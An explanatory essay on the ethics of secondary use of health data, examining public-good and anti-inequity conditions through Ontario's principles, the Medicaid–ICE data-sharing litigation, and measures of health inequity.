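# Public Good and Equity in the Secondary Use of Health Data, and How They Relate to AI Ethics Declarations

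## What secondary use of health data is, and the claim about fairness

Health data are the records that hospitals and doctors create when they treat patients, such as diagnoses, test results, prescriptions, scans and bills. Researchers, health planners, drug companies and software developers also want these records for their own purposes, which is usually called secondary use. For about twenty years, governments and professional bodies have argued over who may reuse health records and on what terms, and much of the argument has been about privacy. Fairness to society is a separate issue, because a company can keep every patient's identity secret and still use their records in a way that benefits only itself or leaves the worst-off further behind. One influential view therefore holds that a secondary use is fair only if it serves the public good and neither causes nor worsens inequities in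 health.

### One record and its uses

Primary use of health data is the use of a patient's data to care for that patient. Secondary use is any other use of the data. The 2022 main report of the Ontario Health Data Council, which the province's health minister convened for advice on managing health data, gives the example of Ali, an 80-year-old with several chronic illnesses who lives alone in the countryside. He was prescribed a new drug. His records were kept in separate places, so the people treating him did not know that a similar drug had once given him side effects. Looking up that information to treat him would have been primary use.

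If the visit was to a hospital, the hospital is the data holder, the organisation that keeps the record. Death registries, research bodies and companies that make wellness apps are also data holders under the European Union's 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space, which sets common rules for health records across the member states.

The council followed Ali's data as far as its use in planning. A health planner combines his record with those of similar patients, finds that they have a higher risk of falling, and sets up prevention programmes across the province. The remaining uses are hypothetical. A university team links his hospital and pharmacy records to find out whether the new drug makes old people fall. A company licenses the prescribing data and builds a drug-interaction alert, which it sells to hospitals. A developer trains an AI model on his record and several hundred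 thousand others to predict who will fall next year, and markets it abroad. Ali stands to gain from the planner's work, but it is much harder to say what he gains from the exported model.

A data access body is the committee or authority that decides whether each of these people may have the data, and on what terms. Ontario had no such body for the whole system when the council wrote; each holder decided at its own discretion, and many refused for fear of breaking privacy law. The European regulation requires every member state to designate at least one. An applicant must explain the intended use and expected benefit, and the body normally has three months to grant or refuse a permit. Permit holders then work on the records inside a secure computing environment and may not take personal data out of it. The rules on secondary use do not apply until 26 March 2029, according to *Health data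 holders and the European Health Data Space (EHDS) regulation* (2025), a flyer from SPMS, a Portuguese health ministry body.

The form of the data also matters. Identifiable data carry Ali's name or health number, or enough detail (a rare diagnosis, a village, a date of birth) to work out who he is. In pseudonymised data, a code replaces the direct identifiers, and somebody keeps the key, so re-identification remains possible. The university team would probably need pseudonymised data, because it needs a stable code to tell that the man who collected a prescription in March is the man who broke his hip in June. Anonymous data no longer relate to anyone a user could identify. A table of falls by age and district is a simple example, and might be all the planner needs. Under the European regulation, anonymous data are the default. An applicant who wants pseudonymised records has to show that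 the purpose requires them, and only the access body or a trusted third party may hold the key.

Whether Ali has any say varies from place to place. Under a consent rule, nobody reuses his record until he agrees, either to one study or to a broad range of future uses. Under an opt-out rule, reuse goes ahead unless he objects. England has an opt-out for research and planning. NHS England's *National data opt-out* describes how the health service records an objection against the patient's NHS number and keeps it there, even after death, unless the patient changes their mind. The law can also allow use without consent for the sake of the community, whatever the patient might have preferred. Systems mix these rules. In a 2024 compromise text on the European regulation, the Council of the European Union gave patients in every member state a right to opt out of secondary use, but allowed governments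 to make justified exceptions, including for research that public bodies carry out for important reasons of public interest.

### The term and the case against it

An often-cited definition comes from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a society for specialists in health information. In April 2006 it held a two-day meeting of 36 people from healthcare providers, technology vendors, drug companies, government agencies and other organizations, with GlaxoSmithKline, Lockheed Martin and Pfizer as the principal sponsors. The resulting paper, *Toward a National Framework for the Secondary Use of Health Data* (Safran, Bloomrosen and colleagues, 2007), defines secondary use as "non-direct care use" of personal health information. Its open-ended list of such uses includes analysis, research, measurement of quality and safety, public health, payment, accreditation of providers, and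 marketing and other business, "including strictly commercial activities". AMIA's *A Taxonomy of Secondary Uses and Re-Uses of Healthcare Data* (2007) lists more specific uses, such as catching doctors who overbill and aiming advertisements at patients' families.

This definition covers uses whether or not they do any good. The European definition is narrower: secondary use means processing data for purposes set out in the regulation, other than the original purpose of collecting them. The permitted purposes include public health, official statistics, teaching and research, and research includes training algorithms. Advertising appears only on a list of prohibitions. The European Parliament's *European Health Data Space*, a summary of the law, accordingly describes secondary use as use for purposes that "would benefit the society". The wider American definition is more useful for an ethical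 question, because limiting the definition to beneficial uses presupposes the answer.

The two definitions also differ on billing. AMIA counts payment as a secondary use, while the European regulation counts reimbursement services as part of primary use. The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (NCVHS), which advises the US health secretary, wanted to drop the term "secondary use" and gave its reasons in *Enhanced Protections for Uses of Health Data* (2007), after a summer of hearings. One was that people drew the line between primary and secondary in different places. Another was that grouping many uses under one label might lead regulators to treat them all the same, when different uses may need different protections. The committee also thought the word "secondary" suggested that these uses mattered less. It proposed naming each use instead, such as reporting a communicable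 disease to the public health authorities.

Few people took the advice, but Safran and Steven Labkoff, who both helped write the 2007 paper, have since endorsed it. In *From Data Stewardship to Model Stewardship*, Rozenblit, Labkoff and Safran (2026) still used the term but called the advice "even more apt today", arguing that a research study produces findings of limited scope, while training an AI model produces a lasting product that a company can deploy anywhere. They want governance to extend to the models themselves.

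NCVHS's concern about grouping unlike uses together applies to the fairness claim, which sets one rule for all secondary uses. The claim probably withstands this objection, because the rule is a test applied to each use separately, and disease reporting will pass far more easily than targeted advertising. The objection does, however, rule out approving or rejecting secondary use as a whole.

The American term "de-identified data" can also mislead. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law of 1996, a holder can de-identify records by deleting 17 listed items and any other unique identifier, or by having a statistician establish that the chance of identifying anyone is extremely small. Data that meet this legal standard may still not be anonymous, and members of the AMIA panel could not agree whether true anonymisation is possible. Yet NCVHS pointed out that records meeting the standard fall outside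 HIPAA's protections, and it singled out their sale as needing more study. A system designed only to protect privacy therefore places few limits on how these records are used, and even perfect anonymisation would leave open the question of who benefits and who loses.

### The claim in two parts

The claim is that a secondary use of health data is fair to society only if it meets two conditions. The public-good condition requires the use to serve the public good. The anti-inequity condition requires that the use neither create nor worsen health inequities, which are avoidable and unjust differences in health between groups.

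A use can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. If a drug company used Ali's record to target advertisements at people like him, the advertisements might leave the health gap between rich and poor unchanged but do nothing for the public. The model that predicts falls might prevent thousands of injuries but work badly for people in remote places whose records are sparse, so that they drop further behind everyone else. Meeting both conditions is necessary but not enough to make a use acceptable, since the use may still breach a patient's confidence or break the law.

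This claim combines ideas from several documents with quite different aims. Safran and colleagues reported the AMIA panel's belief that reuse can further the public good with the right safeguards and policies. Witnesses before NCVHS warned of discrimination and of harm to whole groups. The European Union's regulation requires applicants to state the expected benefit and prohibits users from using the data to make decisions detrimental to a person or a group. The meaning of "public good" also varies among the documents that use the phrase.

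### Ontario's five principles

The two halves stand together most clearly in the Ontario Health Data Council's *Digital Society Working Group Report* (2022). Its twelve authors, who included health administrators, privacy officials, legal scholars and a bioethicist, dated it 23 February 2022, and it came out later. Their task was to draw up ethical principles for the use of health information in the province, and they settled on five:

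- Data for Good
- Respect for Persons, Communities, and Groups
- Protect Against Harms
- Equity
- Transparency and Accountability

"Data for Good" restates the public-good condition. The group wrote that collecting, using and disclosing health information "should benefit persons, groups, and society at large". It explained that this means having a positive impact on life and well-being and promoting social values and goals, and that those in charge should actively look for opportunities to use information in this way. It also said that anyone who wants access should identify how the use will improve the health of Ontario's residents or the healthcare system.

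Under "Equity", the same activities "should promote health equity in Ontario". They should reduce or eliminate existing inequitable disparities "whenever possible" and "should not result in new health inequities". In the accompanying text, the group added that the activities should not make existing inequities worse, and that those responsible should always try to improve conditions for the worst-off population. In its first recommendation, the group combined the two principles, stating that people using data to benefit Ontarians should not reinforce old health inequities or create new ones.

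The remaining principles concern matters that the fairness claim does not cover. Respect includes seeking consent where possible and proceeding without it only where justified. Protection against harms applies to groups and society as well as the people in the records. Transparency and accountability mean that people should know how others use their information and that enforceable rules should bind those who use it.

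The two-part claim is more modest than the Ontario text about health gaps. The working group wanted data to narrow them, whereas the anti-inequity condition requires only that a reuse not widen them or create new ones. But the claim is also much stricter, because the group asked decision-makers to "consider" all five principles and build them into their plans, without saying that a use failing one of them may not proceed. The words "only if" are a reconstruction. It's a reasonable one, given what the group asked of applicants, but a hospital could follow the Ontario principles in good faith without treating either condition as a veto.

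The group applied its principles to de-identified and statistical information as well as to personal records, because a study can stigmatise a community without identifying anyone in it, and one person cannot consent on behalf of the community. It also declined to say that people own their health information. In its view, people have interests in that information and rights such as access, but these are not property rights. The AMIA panel had also thought ownership a distraction from questions of access and control. This position gives the fairness claim some support, because if patients simply owned their records, fair reuse might require only a willing seller and a willing buyer.

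The working group also wrote that "[a] blanket refusal to use health data is also unethical", because refusal causes harm and forgoes great benefits. The parent council pointed to the COVID-19 pandemic, when Ontario at first lacked the social and demographic data that would have shown which communities were most at risk. Once officials had such data, they used them to direct outreach and pop-up vaccination clinics to particular communities. This is fair evidence against a blanket refusal, but it does not show that any particular applicant should get access. A company selling a falls model would still have to justify its own request.

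The Ontario Health Data Council adopted the five principles with small changes of wording and added respect for the data sovereignty of First Nations, Inuit and Métis peoples. It also recommended governing health data "as a public good" and enabling "sharing by default", which favours use rather more than its working group had. How far policy should favour use depends on what counts as a benefit. The working group's members agreed that the province should pursue benefits to Ontarians, but wrote that it was "less clear" what those benefits were, and recommended that experts, guided by public consultation, develop a framework to define them.

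## Public good, public interest and public benefit

The Ontario working group could not say exactly what counted as a benefit. The question is harder because people who write health data policy use "public good", "public interest" and "public benefit" more or less interchangeably, even though the phrases mean different things. A use of data can meet the first but neither of the others.

### The economic definition

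Economists define a public good as one that a person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. Street lighting is the usual example. A person walking under a lamp leaves just as much light for the next, and the town cannot practically darken the street only for people who haven't paid their taxes.

Health data meet only the first half of the definition. When the university team studies Ali's prescriptions, his record stays as it was, and the planner and a hundred other teams can still use it. However, a secure computing environment has room for only so many users, and every extra table that researchers publish makes patients slightly easier to identify, so use can reduce privacy even though it leaves the records intact. Health data do not meet the second half of the definition, because a hospital can refuse access, and a data access body exists largely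 to admit some applicants and turn others away. Economists call a good of this kind, such as subscription television, a club good.

The power to refuse also depends on who has copies. A hospital that has shared a file can forbid the recipient to pass it on, but it can no longer prevent that by restricting access to its own copy.

A published finding is much closer to a public good than the data behind it. Once the university team reports that the new drug makes old people fall, any doctor can use the finding without leaving less of it for others. Economists' standard argument for public funding is that private firms supply too little of a good when they cannot charge everyone who gains from it. That argument applies well to findings but less well to the records, since a company that holds them can charge for access, and many do.

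### "A public good" and "for the public good"

When the Ontario Health Data Council recommended governing health data "as a public good", it probably meant that the data are a shared resource and that holders should not hoard them. It almost certainly did not mean that everyone should be able to read Ali's record. Calling data a public good in this sense is a claim about what kind of thing they are and who should have access to them. It neither implies nor follows from the claim that a particular use is for the public good, which is about the purpose and effects of that use.

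Whether something is a public good in the economic sense does not determine whether it serves the public good. If somebody posted a list of every patient in Ontario with their diagnoses on the open internet, the list would be a public good in the economic sense, because anyone could read it without using it up and nobody could keep others out, but publishing it would be disastrous. A hip replacement is a private good, because only one patient can have it and the hospital can refuse to operate, yet a health service that provides hip replacements serves the public good.

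The economic idea gives some support to "sharing by default", since it seems wasteful to refuse a use that leaves no less for other users. But the definition covers only the effect on other users and leaves out the patients whom the data describe. A hundred teams can study Ali's record without getting in each other's way, but he bears the risk from all of them. Calling health data a public good therefore settles very little about any particular use, and the public-good condition has to use the phrase in its ordinary sense, the well-being of the community.

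### Permission and gain

Public interest is the legal or ethical reason for allowing a use of data for the sake of the community, sometimes without individual consent. Public benefit is the actual or expected gain to people other than the data user, assessed for a particular use. England's National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, has built a test around public benefit.

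Public interest and public benefit often go together, because an expected benefit is usually the main reason for giving permission. But one can occur without the other. An ethics committee might rightly let a team use records without consent for a promising study that then fails because the records are too incomplete. The permission was in the public interest, but no benefit followed. Or a study might benefit some patients while exposing others to so much stigma that no committee should have allowed it.

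In many countries, a research ethics committee may waive consent and let researchers use records without asking the patients if the research is valuable enough. The rules describe that value variously as public interest, public benefit, public good or social value. In *Public interest in health data research* (2020), the bioethicists Angela Ballantyne and G. Owen Schaefer argued for a single term, for the sake of clarity, transparency and consistency. They chose "public interest" as the broadest, covering a study's bad effects as well as its good ones, and justice and rights as well as welfare. They expected waivers to matter more because demand for health data was rising while specific consent was becoming less practicable and anonymisation less effective. They offered their proposal as groundwork and left the precise conditions under which a study advances the public interest for further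 discussion.

The breadth of public interest matters when, for example, a study links psychiatric records to postcodes. A committee that considers only the public benefit will estimate how far the study might improve services, but it has no obvious place to record that the results could stigmatise a neighbourhood, or that patients gave their psychiatrists this information in confidence. A committee deciding whether the study is in the public interest has to consider both points as well.

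A published reply, *The perils of a broad approach to public interest in health data research*, criticizes this breadth, and the objection is serious. If a term covers every consideration and ranks none of them, two committees can reach opposite decisions on the same application while both using the term correctly. Patients then cannot predict what will happen to their records. Courts and governments have also long invoked "public interest" for policing, national security and many other purposes, so a committee that adopts the term may allow purposes unrelated to health.

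Much of Ballantyne and Schaefer's case still holds. A final decision about a use of data has to consider harms and rights, which a tally of gains cannot do. Their argument for a single term is weaker, since committees that agree on a word may still disagree about what it requires. It is also doubtful that the broadest term is the best one. A committee could consider the same issues by requiring a public benefit and testing separately for harms and breaches of rights. It would then have to show how it answered each question.

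Under the fairness claim, a use of health data must meet the anti-inequity condition however much good it does. If justice were instead one consideration among several within the public interest, a large enough gain in average health could outweigh a wider gap between rich and poor. Whether the condition should be this strict is a separate question, but anyone who uses "in the public interest" as shorthand for the two conditions inadvertently drops that strictness.

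### Which public

All of these phrases leave open who the public is. The Ontario group had the province's residents in mind. The definition of public benefit given above has no geographic limit, since it counts everyone but the data user.

A use of health data seems able to serve the public even when few people gain from it. A hospital might use its records to find out why infections are common on one ward, which would help only its own patients. Research on a rare disease may help only a few hundred people, and nobody thinks it private for that reason. The size of the group probably matters less than whether it is open. Anyone might fall ill or arrive at that hospital, whereas a company's shareholders are a closed group. English charity law makes a similar distinction. A charity has to benefit the public or a section of it, and people connected only by family or employer generally do not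 qualify as a section of the public.

Future patients have to count as well. A study of falls may take years to change what doctors prescribe, and Ali, who is 80, may not benefit from it. A rule that counted only benefits to people now in the records would therefore exclude most research. But an applicant can claim almost any gain for future patients, who cannot complain if it never arrives.

The hardest question is whether benefits to people abroad count as public benefit. If a developer trains a model on Ontario's records and sells it in Portugal, a woman in Lisbon who avoids a hip fracture because of it gains as much as a woman in Ottawa would. It would be odd to ignore her, particularly as nobody would ignore foreign patients who gain from a published drug-safety finding. Ontarians may reasonably ask why they should bear the risk and pay for the records while others get the product, but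 that objection is about how the benefit is shared and does not reduce the benefit in Lisbon.

The most defensible approach is probably to count benefits to everyone when judging whether a use does good, and to let a publicly funded data holder ask separately what its own population receives. The people in the records must also be counted as people the use may harm. This mattered a good deal in the Medicaid case.

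### Three test cases

In the drug-safety study, the university team finds out whether the new drug is linked to falls and publishes the result. Doctors everywhere can use it, even if the drug turns out to be harmless, because they can then go on prescribing it with more confidence. There is also a reasonable public-interest argument for proceeding without individual consent. Some of the patients who fell will have died or moved into nursing homes where the team cannot reach them, and leaving them out could hide the effect the team is looking for. The patients bear some risk to their privacy, which pseudonymisation and a secure environment reduce.

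Now suppose that the same team analyses the same records and finds that the drug does cause falls, but never publishes because the grant runs out or the sponsor dislikes the result. Approving the study was still in the public interest, because the committee had good reason to expect a benefit. But the study produces no actual public benefit. The researchers have learned something, but their gain does not count because they are the data users. In economic terms, the finding is now in the same position as the data, since any number of people could use it but its owners exclude them.

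Whether the use served the public good depends on when one judges it. When a committee approves a project, it can assess only the expected benefit, so the public-good condition will always let some useless projects through. The committee can narrow the gap between expected and actual benefit by making publication a term of the permit. Leaving a sound study unpublished arguably also does some harm, because patients have run a risk for nothing and go on taking the drug.

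In the third case, marketing, a company obtains a list of people with diabetes and sends them advertisements for its new medicine. Some of them may ask their doctors about it and end up on a better treatment, so there is some benefit to others. If public benefit means any gain to anyone but the data user, this use qualifies, and so would nearly every other. The definition is useful only if the assessment also covers how large the gain is and whether the company needed the diagnoses to produce it, since it could have advertised to everybody or written to doctors.

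Even a large gain might not make the marketing acceptable, because patients disclosed their illness to get treatment, and a letter may reveal it to the rest of the household. These objections concern confidence and rights, which Ballantyne and Schaefer's broader notion handles better than a measure of benefit does. The company's profit motive is not one of the objections, since drug companies also profit from uses that help patients a great deal.

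### Medicaid records and immigration enforcement

Medicaid is the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The states run it with a federal agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), and must send CMS data on the people whose care the federal government helps to fund. Immigrants without legal status cannot enrol, but Medicaid may pay hospitals for their emergency treatment, and the states report those payments too.

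For years the government told patients it would not use these data against them. CMS's *Notice of Medicaid Information Sharing* (2025) reproduces the assurance from its website, which was that nothing applicants disclosed about their immigration status would be used to enforce immigration law. The assurance rested on a 2013 policy of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that finds and deports people in the country unlawfully.

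In June 2025, according to a group of states that sued the following month, CMS secretly passed Medicaid records to ICE's parent body, the Department of Homeland Security. The two agencies then made an agreement that gave ICE direct access to a national database of more than 78 million people's records, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* recounts. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily barred ICE from using the data of the states that had sued. He objected that the agencies had abandoned the old policy without a reasoned decision, even though patients, doctors and states had relied on it. He did not consider it categorically unlawful for the department to obtain such data.

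ICE withdrew its 2013 policy in October, and in November CMS explained that the data would help ICE preserve national security and public safety more efficiently. CMS gave "little to no weight" to anyone's reliance on the earlier promises, because a 1952 federal law had always entitled the immigration authorities to information about noncitizens' whereabouts. It gave the same weight to warnings from states and doctors that frightened people would avoid care and that this would harm public health, reasoning that Congress had created both the limited benefits and the authorities' right to the information.

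Chhabria accepted part of this in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (29 December 2025). He wrote that the agencies' documents were "hardly masterpieces" but met a highly deferential legal standard, and that statute clearly authorised sharing basic details. CMS could therefore give ICE the citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people not lawfully residing in the country. He barred CMS from sharing any other data from the 22 states in the case, including medical information, which he found hard to imagine ICE needing for any legitimate purpose. If CMS could not separate the permitted details from the rest, it could not share them at all.

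That last requirement may be very hard to meet. KFF, an American health policy organisation, reports in *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026) that the version of the database researchers use has no marker for people in the country unlawfully. The nearest category covers everyone who qualifies only for emergency payments, including lawful immigrants still in a five-year waiting period. CMS may hold better data than researchers can see, but in January 2026 it sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally, and another on refugees in Minnesota that included US citizens.

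*ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (NHPR, 2026) describes what happened next. Federal officials admitted that these transfers went beyond the order, and in late May Chhabria paused the sharing of data for immigration enforcement. CMS then sent the larger file again, by mistake according to the government, while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted it, searched more widely and found that half a dozen of its users still had the January copy. ICE had also passed the January data to Palantir, a data analytics firm that runs an app showing ICE agents the addresses of people who may be subject to deportation. Palantir said the dataset had been purged, but an ICE official told the court that it was technically difficult to promise that every version of the file had been found. Once the government had shared the data, it could no longer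 say with confidence who had them, which is how the power to exclude tends to fail in practice.

According to a trade press report, Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*, Chhabria held in the latest ruling, on 3 September 2026, that ICE may not have the data of immigrants with valid visas. He also told the two sides to agree on protection for others who are lawfully but temporarily in the country. Becker's did not report whether the pause from May was still in force. The limits bind CMS only for data from the 22 states, so it can still share data from other states. In a separate case, Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that a federal judge in New York declined to stop the health department from sharing aid recipients' details with other agencies, because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm.

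The law therefore permits this use for the sake of the community, without the patients' consent, for a limited set of people and details. At least for now, that use is in the public interest in the legal sense. The public benefit is harder to establish. CMS claimed that enforcement would be more efficient but did not estimate by how much, and it claimed no gain in health. There is some evidence of harm. In a KFF/*New York Times* survey, 14% of immigrant adults reported that they or a relative had avoided medical care since January 2025 because of immigration-related concerns, as did 48% of those who were probably undocumented. The survey came before CMS's notice and covered immigration worries in general, so it does not measure how much of this the data sharing caused. State officials told the court that immigrants were leaving Medicaid and using less emergency and preventive care. They were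 parties to the case, but Chhabria did find that the states were likely to suffer irreparable harm.

Whether using health data for immigration enforcement serves the public good depends on how that condition is read. A supporter can argue that Congress passed the immigration laws and that enforcing them is as much a public purpose as preventing falls. The phrase "public good" alone does not exclude that argument. If the condition means improving health or healthcare, as the Ontario group's instructions to applicants suggest, the use clearly fails it. The narrower reading suits health data better because patients provide the information to get treated. If they come to fear the consequences, some will stay away and the records will become less useful for everyone.

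Someone who prefers the wider reading should still want the harms to patients assessed properly, but CMS dismissed the question without trying to estimate how many people would avoid care or what would happen to them. On either reading, CMS failed to show that the use meets the public-good condition, whatever one thinks of American immigration policy. The episode also bears on the dispute over Ballantyne and Schaefer's proposal. Only a broad notion of public interest can take a broken promise into account, which is a point in its favour. But CMS did consider that promise, in an equally broad balancing exercise, and gave it almost no weight.

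### Later uses that nobody approved

*If you build it, they will come* (O'Doherty, Christofides and colleagues, 2016) listed immigration control among the purposes for which health data collections might be used, nine years before the Medicaid transfers. The paper reviewed uses that the builders of such collections had mostly not foreseen. Some had already happened, including criminal investigations, civil lawsuits and the identification of people killed in disasters. The paper treated healthcare rationing as hypothetical, and gave historical examples of population records that had later helped governments abuse human rights on a large scale.

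O'Doherty and colleagues argue that building a collection changes what a society is able to do, whatever its builders intend. A hospital's paper files are of little use to someone who wants to find every person of a certain kind in the country. With a national database, a single query can find them, and the database stays available to later governments and owners with other priorities. Consent and anonymisation do not address this, because they protect the individual research participant. O'Doherty and colleagues think research ethics committees cannot guard against it either. A committee reviews studies that researchers submit, and a police force or immigration agency with a legal power to demand the data has no reason to apply.

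The Medicaid case supports them on this point. The national database was set up to run an insurance programme, but researchers, including KFF's, came to rely on it too. No ethics committee had a say when ICE obtained access. Centralisation had also taken the decision about access away from the states, which originally held the data. They had to send in their records, and after that their only recourse was to go to court. O'Doherty and colleagues described a milder version in American genetics, where institutions that submitted data to the national database of genotypes and phenotypes could not add their own safeguards beyond enforcing consent.

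Unforeseen uses of health data can be acceptable. Few people would object to using medical records to identify the dead after an earthquake, and a rule that confined data to their original purpose would forbid all secondary use. O'Doherty and colleagues therefore distinguished the subversion of a database from uses that are reasonable but controversial. They wanted democratic scrutiny and decision-making over which collections exist and what they make possible.

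Democratic scrutiny may not have been enough here. An elected Congress wrote the 1952 law, and an elected administration chose to use it. Patients had been relying on a policy that ICE could withdraw with a memorandum. A statute limiting the purposes for which anyone may use Medicaid data would have been harder to undo, although a later Congress could repeal it. The surest protection is for federal agencies to hold less data, since they cannot pass on what they never received. CMS pointed out that states need not send it the records of people whose care the states alone fund. Researchers and health planners would then be unable to use the national database to study those patients.

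## What it means to cause or worsen an inequity

Applying the anti-inequity condition requires deciding which differences in health are inequities and what counts as making one worse. The second decision is hard because the same death rates can support claims both that a gap has narrowed and that it has widened.

### Inequality and inequity

An inequality in health is any difference in health between people or groups, and an inequity is a difference that is also unjust. Men of 80 are more likely to break a hip than men of 30, which is an inequality but not an inequity. The best-known definition comes from a 1990 paper for the European office of the World Health Organization (WHO), in which Margaret Whitehead, a British public health researcher, defined health inequities as differences that are unnecessary, avoidable, unfair and unjust.

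Whitehead and Dahlgren, in *Concepts and principles for tackling social inequities in health* (2006), later described three features that together make a difference in health an inequity. The difference follows a systematic pattern across social groups, social processes produce it (so a society could change it), and people widely consider it unfair. They thought essentially every systematic difference in health between socioeconomic groups within a European country had all three features, since no law of nature makes poor children die at twice the rate of rich ones. They also noted that British public health writers often use "inequalities" to mean inequities, and that some European languages have only one word for both.

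In *Defining equity in health* (2003), Braveman and Gruskin wanted a definition that researchers could use to measure inequity. They define an inequity as a systematic disparity in health, or in its major social determinants, that puts a group with less wealth, power or prestige at a further disadvantage. Lower immunisation rates among girls than boys would be an inequity, but girls' lower average birth weight is not. A disparity can be an inequity even if its immediate cause is unknown, as long as social disadvantage could plausibly play an important part in it. The comparison must be between social groups, and Braveman and Gruskin criticised WHO for a measure that compared healthy individuals with sick ones without regard to who was rich or poor.

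They also dropped "avoidable" from the definition because they thought injustice already implies that somebody could have done otherwise. The word also leaves unclear who must be able to avoid the inequity, since a village may be unable to close a gap that its government could. And some inequities are very hard to remove because doing so would require deep changes in society, but they are no less unjust. These are good reasons not to judge an inequity by how easy it is to fix, but avoidability still matters for the reuse of data because a new use can change what is avoidable.

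*The ideal of equal health revisited* (Norheim and Asada, 2009) describes the early AIDS deaths as tragic but not unfair, because nobody in the early 1980s knew how to prevent or treat the disease. The same deaths would be unfair today because treatment exists. A tool built on reused health records could have a similar effect. Suppose it detects a fatal condition that doctors used to miss, but only city hospitals can afford it. Deaths from the condition in the countryside, which used to be misfortunes, then become inequities, although nobody there is sicker than before. It would be odd to blame the inventor for this, since almost every treatment reaches some people first. The injustice is the failure to extend the tool once it works, and the people who set its price and decide which hospitals get it are responsible for that failure.

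### Four principles

Someone who says that the use of health data should respect equity may have any of four principles in mind:

- **No new inequity:** the use should not open an unjust gap where there was none.
- **No widening:** the use should not make an existing unjust gap larger.
- **Reduction:** the use should make existing unjust gaps smaller.
- **Raising the worst-off:** the use should improve the health of the group whose health is worst.

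The anti-inequity condition combines "no new inequity" with "no widening". The Ontario working group endorsed all four principles within a few sentences, presumably because they often go together, but they can conflict. A system that texts vaccination reminders might narrow the gap between rich and poor districts while opening one between people who read English and people who don't. A health service could reduce a gap by letting its better-off patients get sicker, which would do nothing for the worst-off. A study that changes nobody's health fully meets the anti-inequity condition without reducing a gap or making anyone better off.

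Whitehead and Dahlgren found a similar mixture of aims in health policy. Some governments try only to improve the health of people in poverty, and count any improvement as a success even if the rich gain more. Others try to narrow the gap between the top and bottom of society, or to reduce differences across the whole population, because health tends to get worse with each step down the social scale. Whitehead and Dahlgren want these aims to build on one another. They warn that a country could reduce measured inequality by bringing middle earners closer to high earners while the poor fall further behind. An applicant who promises to narrow a gap should therefore have to say which groups the gap is between.

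### A worked example

Suppose that a developer trains a tool on reused hospital records to warn doctors when a patient is likely to die of a treatable infection. It reduces deaths in both a better-off and a worse-off group:

| Per 1,000 people | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths without the tool | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Deaths with the tool | 6 | 15 | 9 | 2.5 |
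| Survivors without the tool | 990 | 980 | 10 | 1.010 |
| Survivors with the tool | 994 | 985 | 9 | 1.009 |

The difference between the two death rates, an absolute measure of inequality, has narrowed from 10 to 9, so by that measure the tool satisfies both "no widening" and "reduction". It fails both by the ratio, a relative measure, which has grown from 2.0 to 2.5. The tool raises the worst-off on either measure, since five fewer of them die. The gap in deaths already existed, but Braveman and Gruskin include healthcare among the determinants of health, so a tool that works less well for worse-off patients might create a new inequity in care.

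The two measures disagree because the worse-off group started with more deaths. The tool cut that group's deaths by only 25%, compared with 40% in the better-off group, but the 25% cut saved more lives. This often happens in real data. Whitehead and Dahlgren report that between 1995–97 and 2001–03, the death rate from circulatory disease among people under 75 fell from 173 to 129 per 100,000 in the most deprived fifth of local authorities in England, and from 141 to 103 in England as a whole. The difference shrank from 32 to 26, while the ratio rose from 1.22 to 1.25. *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* (Harper, King and colleagues, 2010) reports the same pattern in prostate cancer deaths among black and white American men. Between 1990 and 2005, the difference fell from 42.3 to 31.3 deaths per 100,000, while the ratio rose from 2.18 to 2.38.

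Harper and colleagues argue that choosing between these measures is a value judgement, and that anyone who relies on the ratio alone implicitly treats equality as more important than anything else. They imagine prostate cancer deaths falling to 1.0 per 100,000 among white men and 2.2 among black men. Almost no one would die of the disease, yet the ratio would be slightly higher than in 1990. The ratio can also make a bad trend look good. Between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, obesity rose from 13.8% to 24.1% among American men with little education and from 8.6% to 17.1% among the better educated. The ratio fell from 1.60 to 1.41, while the difference grew from 5.2 to 7 percentage points.

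They are right about the ratio, but the difference doesn't measure overall health either. If an epidemic killed another 50 people per 1,000 in each group, the difference would still be 10. Anyone judging the tool needs each group's death rate.

The ratio also depends on whether one counts deaths or survivors. In the table, the ratio of survivors moves slightly towards equality, while the ratio of deaths moves away from it. The developer could therefore truthfully advertise that its tool narrows the gap, and a critic could use the same trial to show that the tool widens it. Kjellsson, Gerdtham and Petrie warn in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements* that it is easy to present whichever measure supports one's chosen conclusion.

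For the anti-inequity condition, the difference in deaths is probably the better test, because it measures how many more people die in one group than in the other. But the ratio is a useful warning. If the tool had cut deaths by 40% in both groups, the worse-off group would have had 12 deaths per 1,000 instead of 15. A data access body could reasonably ask why the tool did not prevent those three additional deaths. The group's records may have been too sparse to train the tool well, or its hospitals may have had too few staff to act on the tool's warnings. Some patients may have refused the treatment. Whitehead and Dahlgren accept that people may decline a service, but only after someone has checked that distance, cost or social barriers did not keep them away.

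### Levelling down

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the access body applies "no widening" strictly, using the ratio of deaths. It refuses the developer's application. The ratio stays at 2.0, but 30 people die instead of 21. Five of the nine extra deaths are in the worse-off group, which the refusal was supposed to protect.

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, named this kind of problem the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must be in one way an improvement, even if some people end up worse off and nobody ends up better off. On this view, blinding everyone who can see would be in one way good, because the blind would no longer be worse off than others, and many people find that conclusion absurd.

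Refusing the tool is even worse than levelling down, because it harms both groups. A closer parallel would be refusing a tool that cut deaths from 10 to 6 in the better-off group but left them at 20 in the worse-off group. That tool would widen the gap on both measures, so the access body could not avoid the problem by switching measures. If it refused the tool, four more people would die and nobody would benefit.

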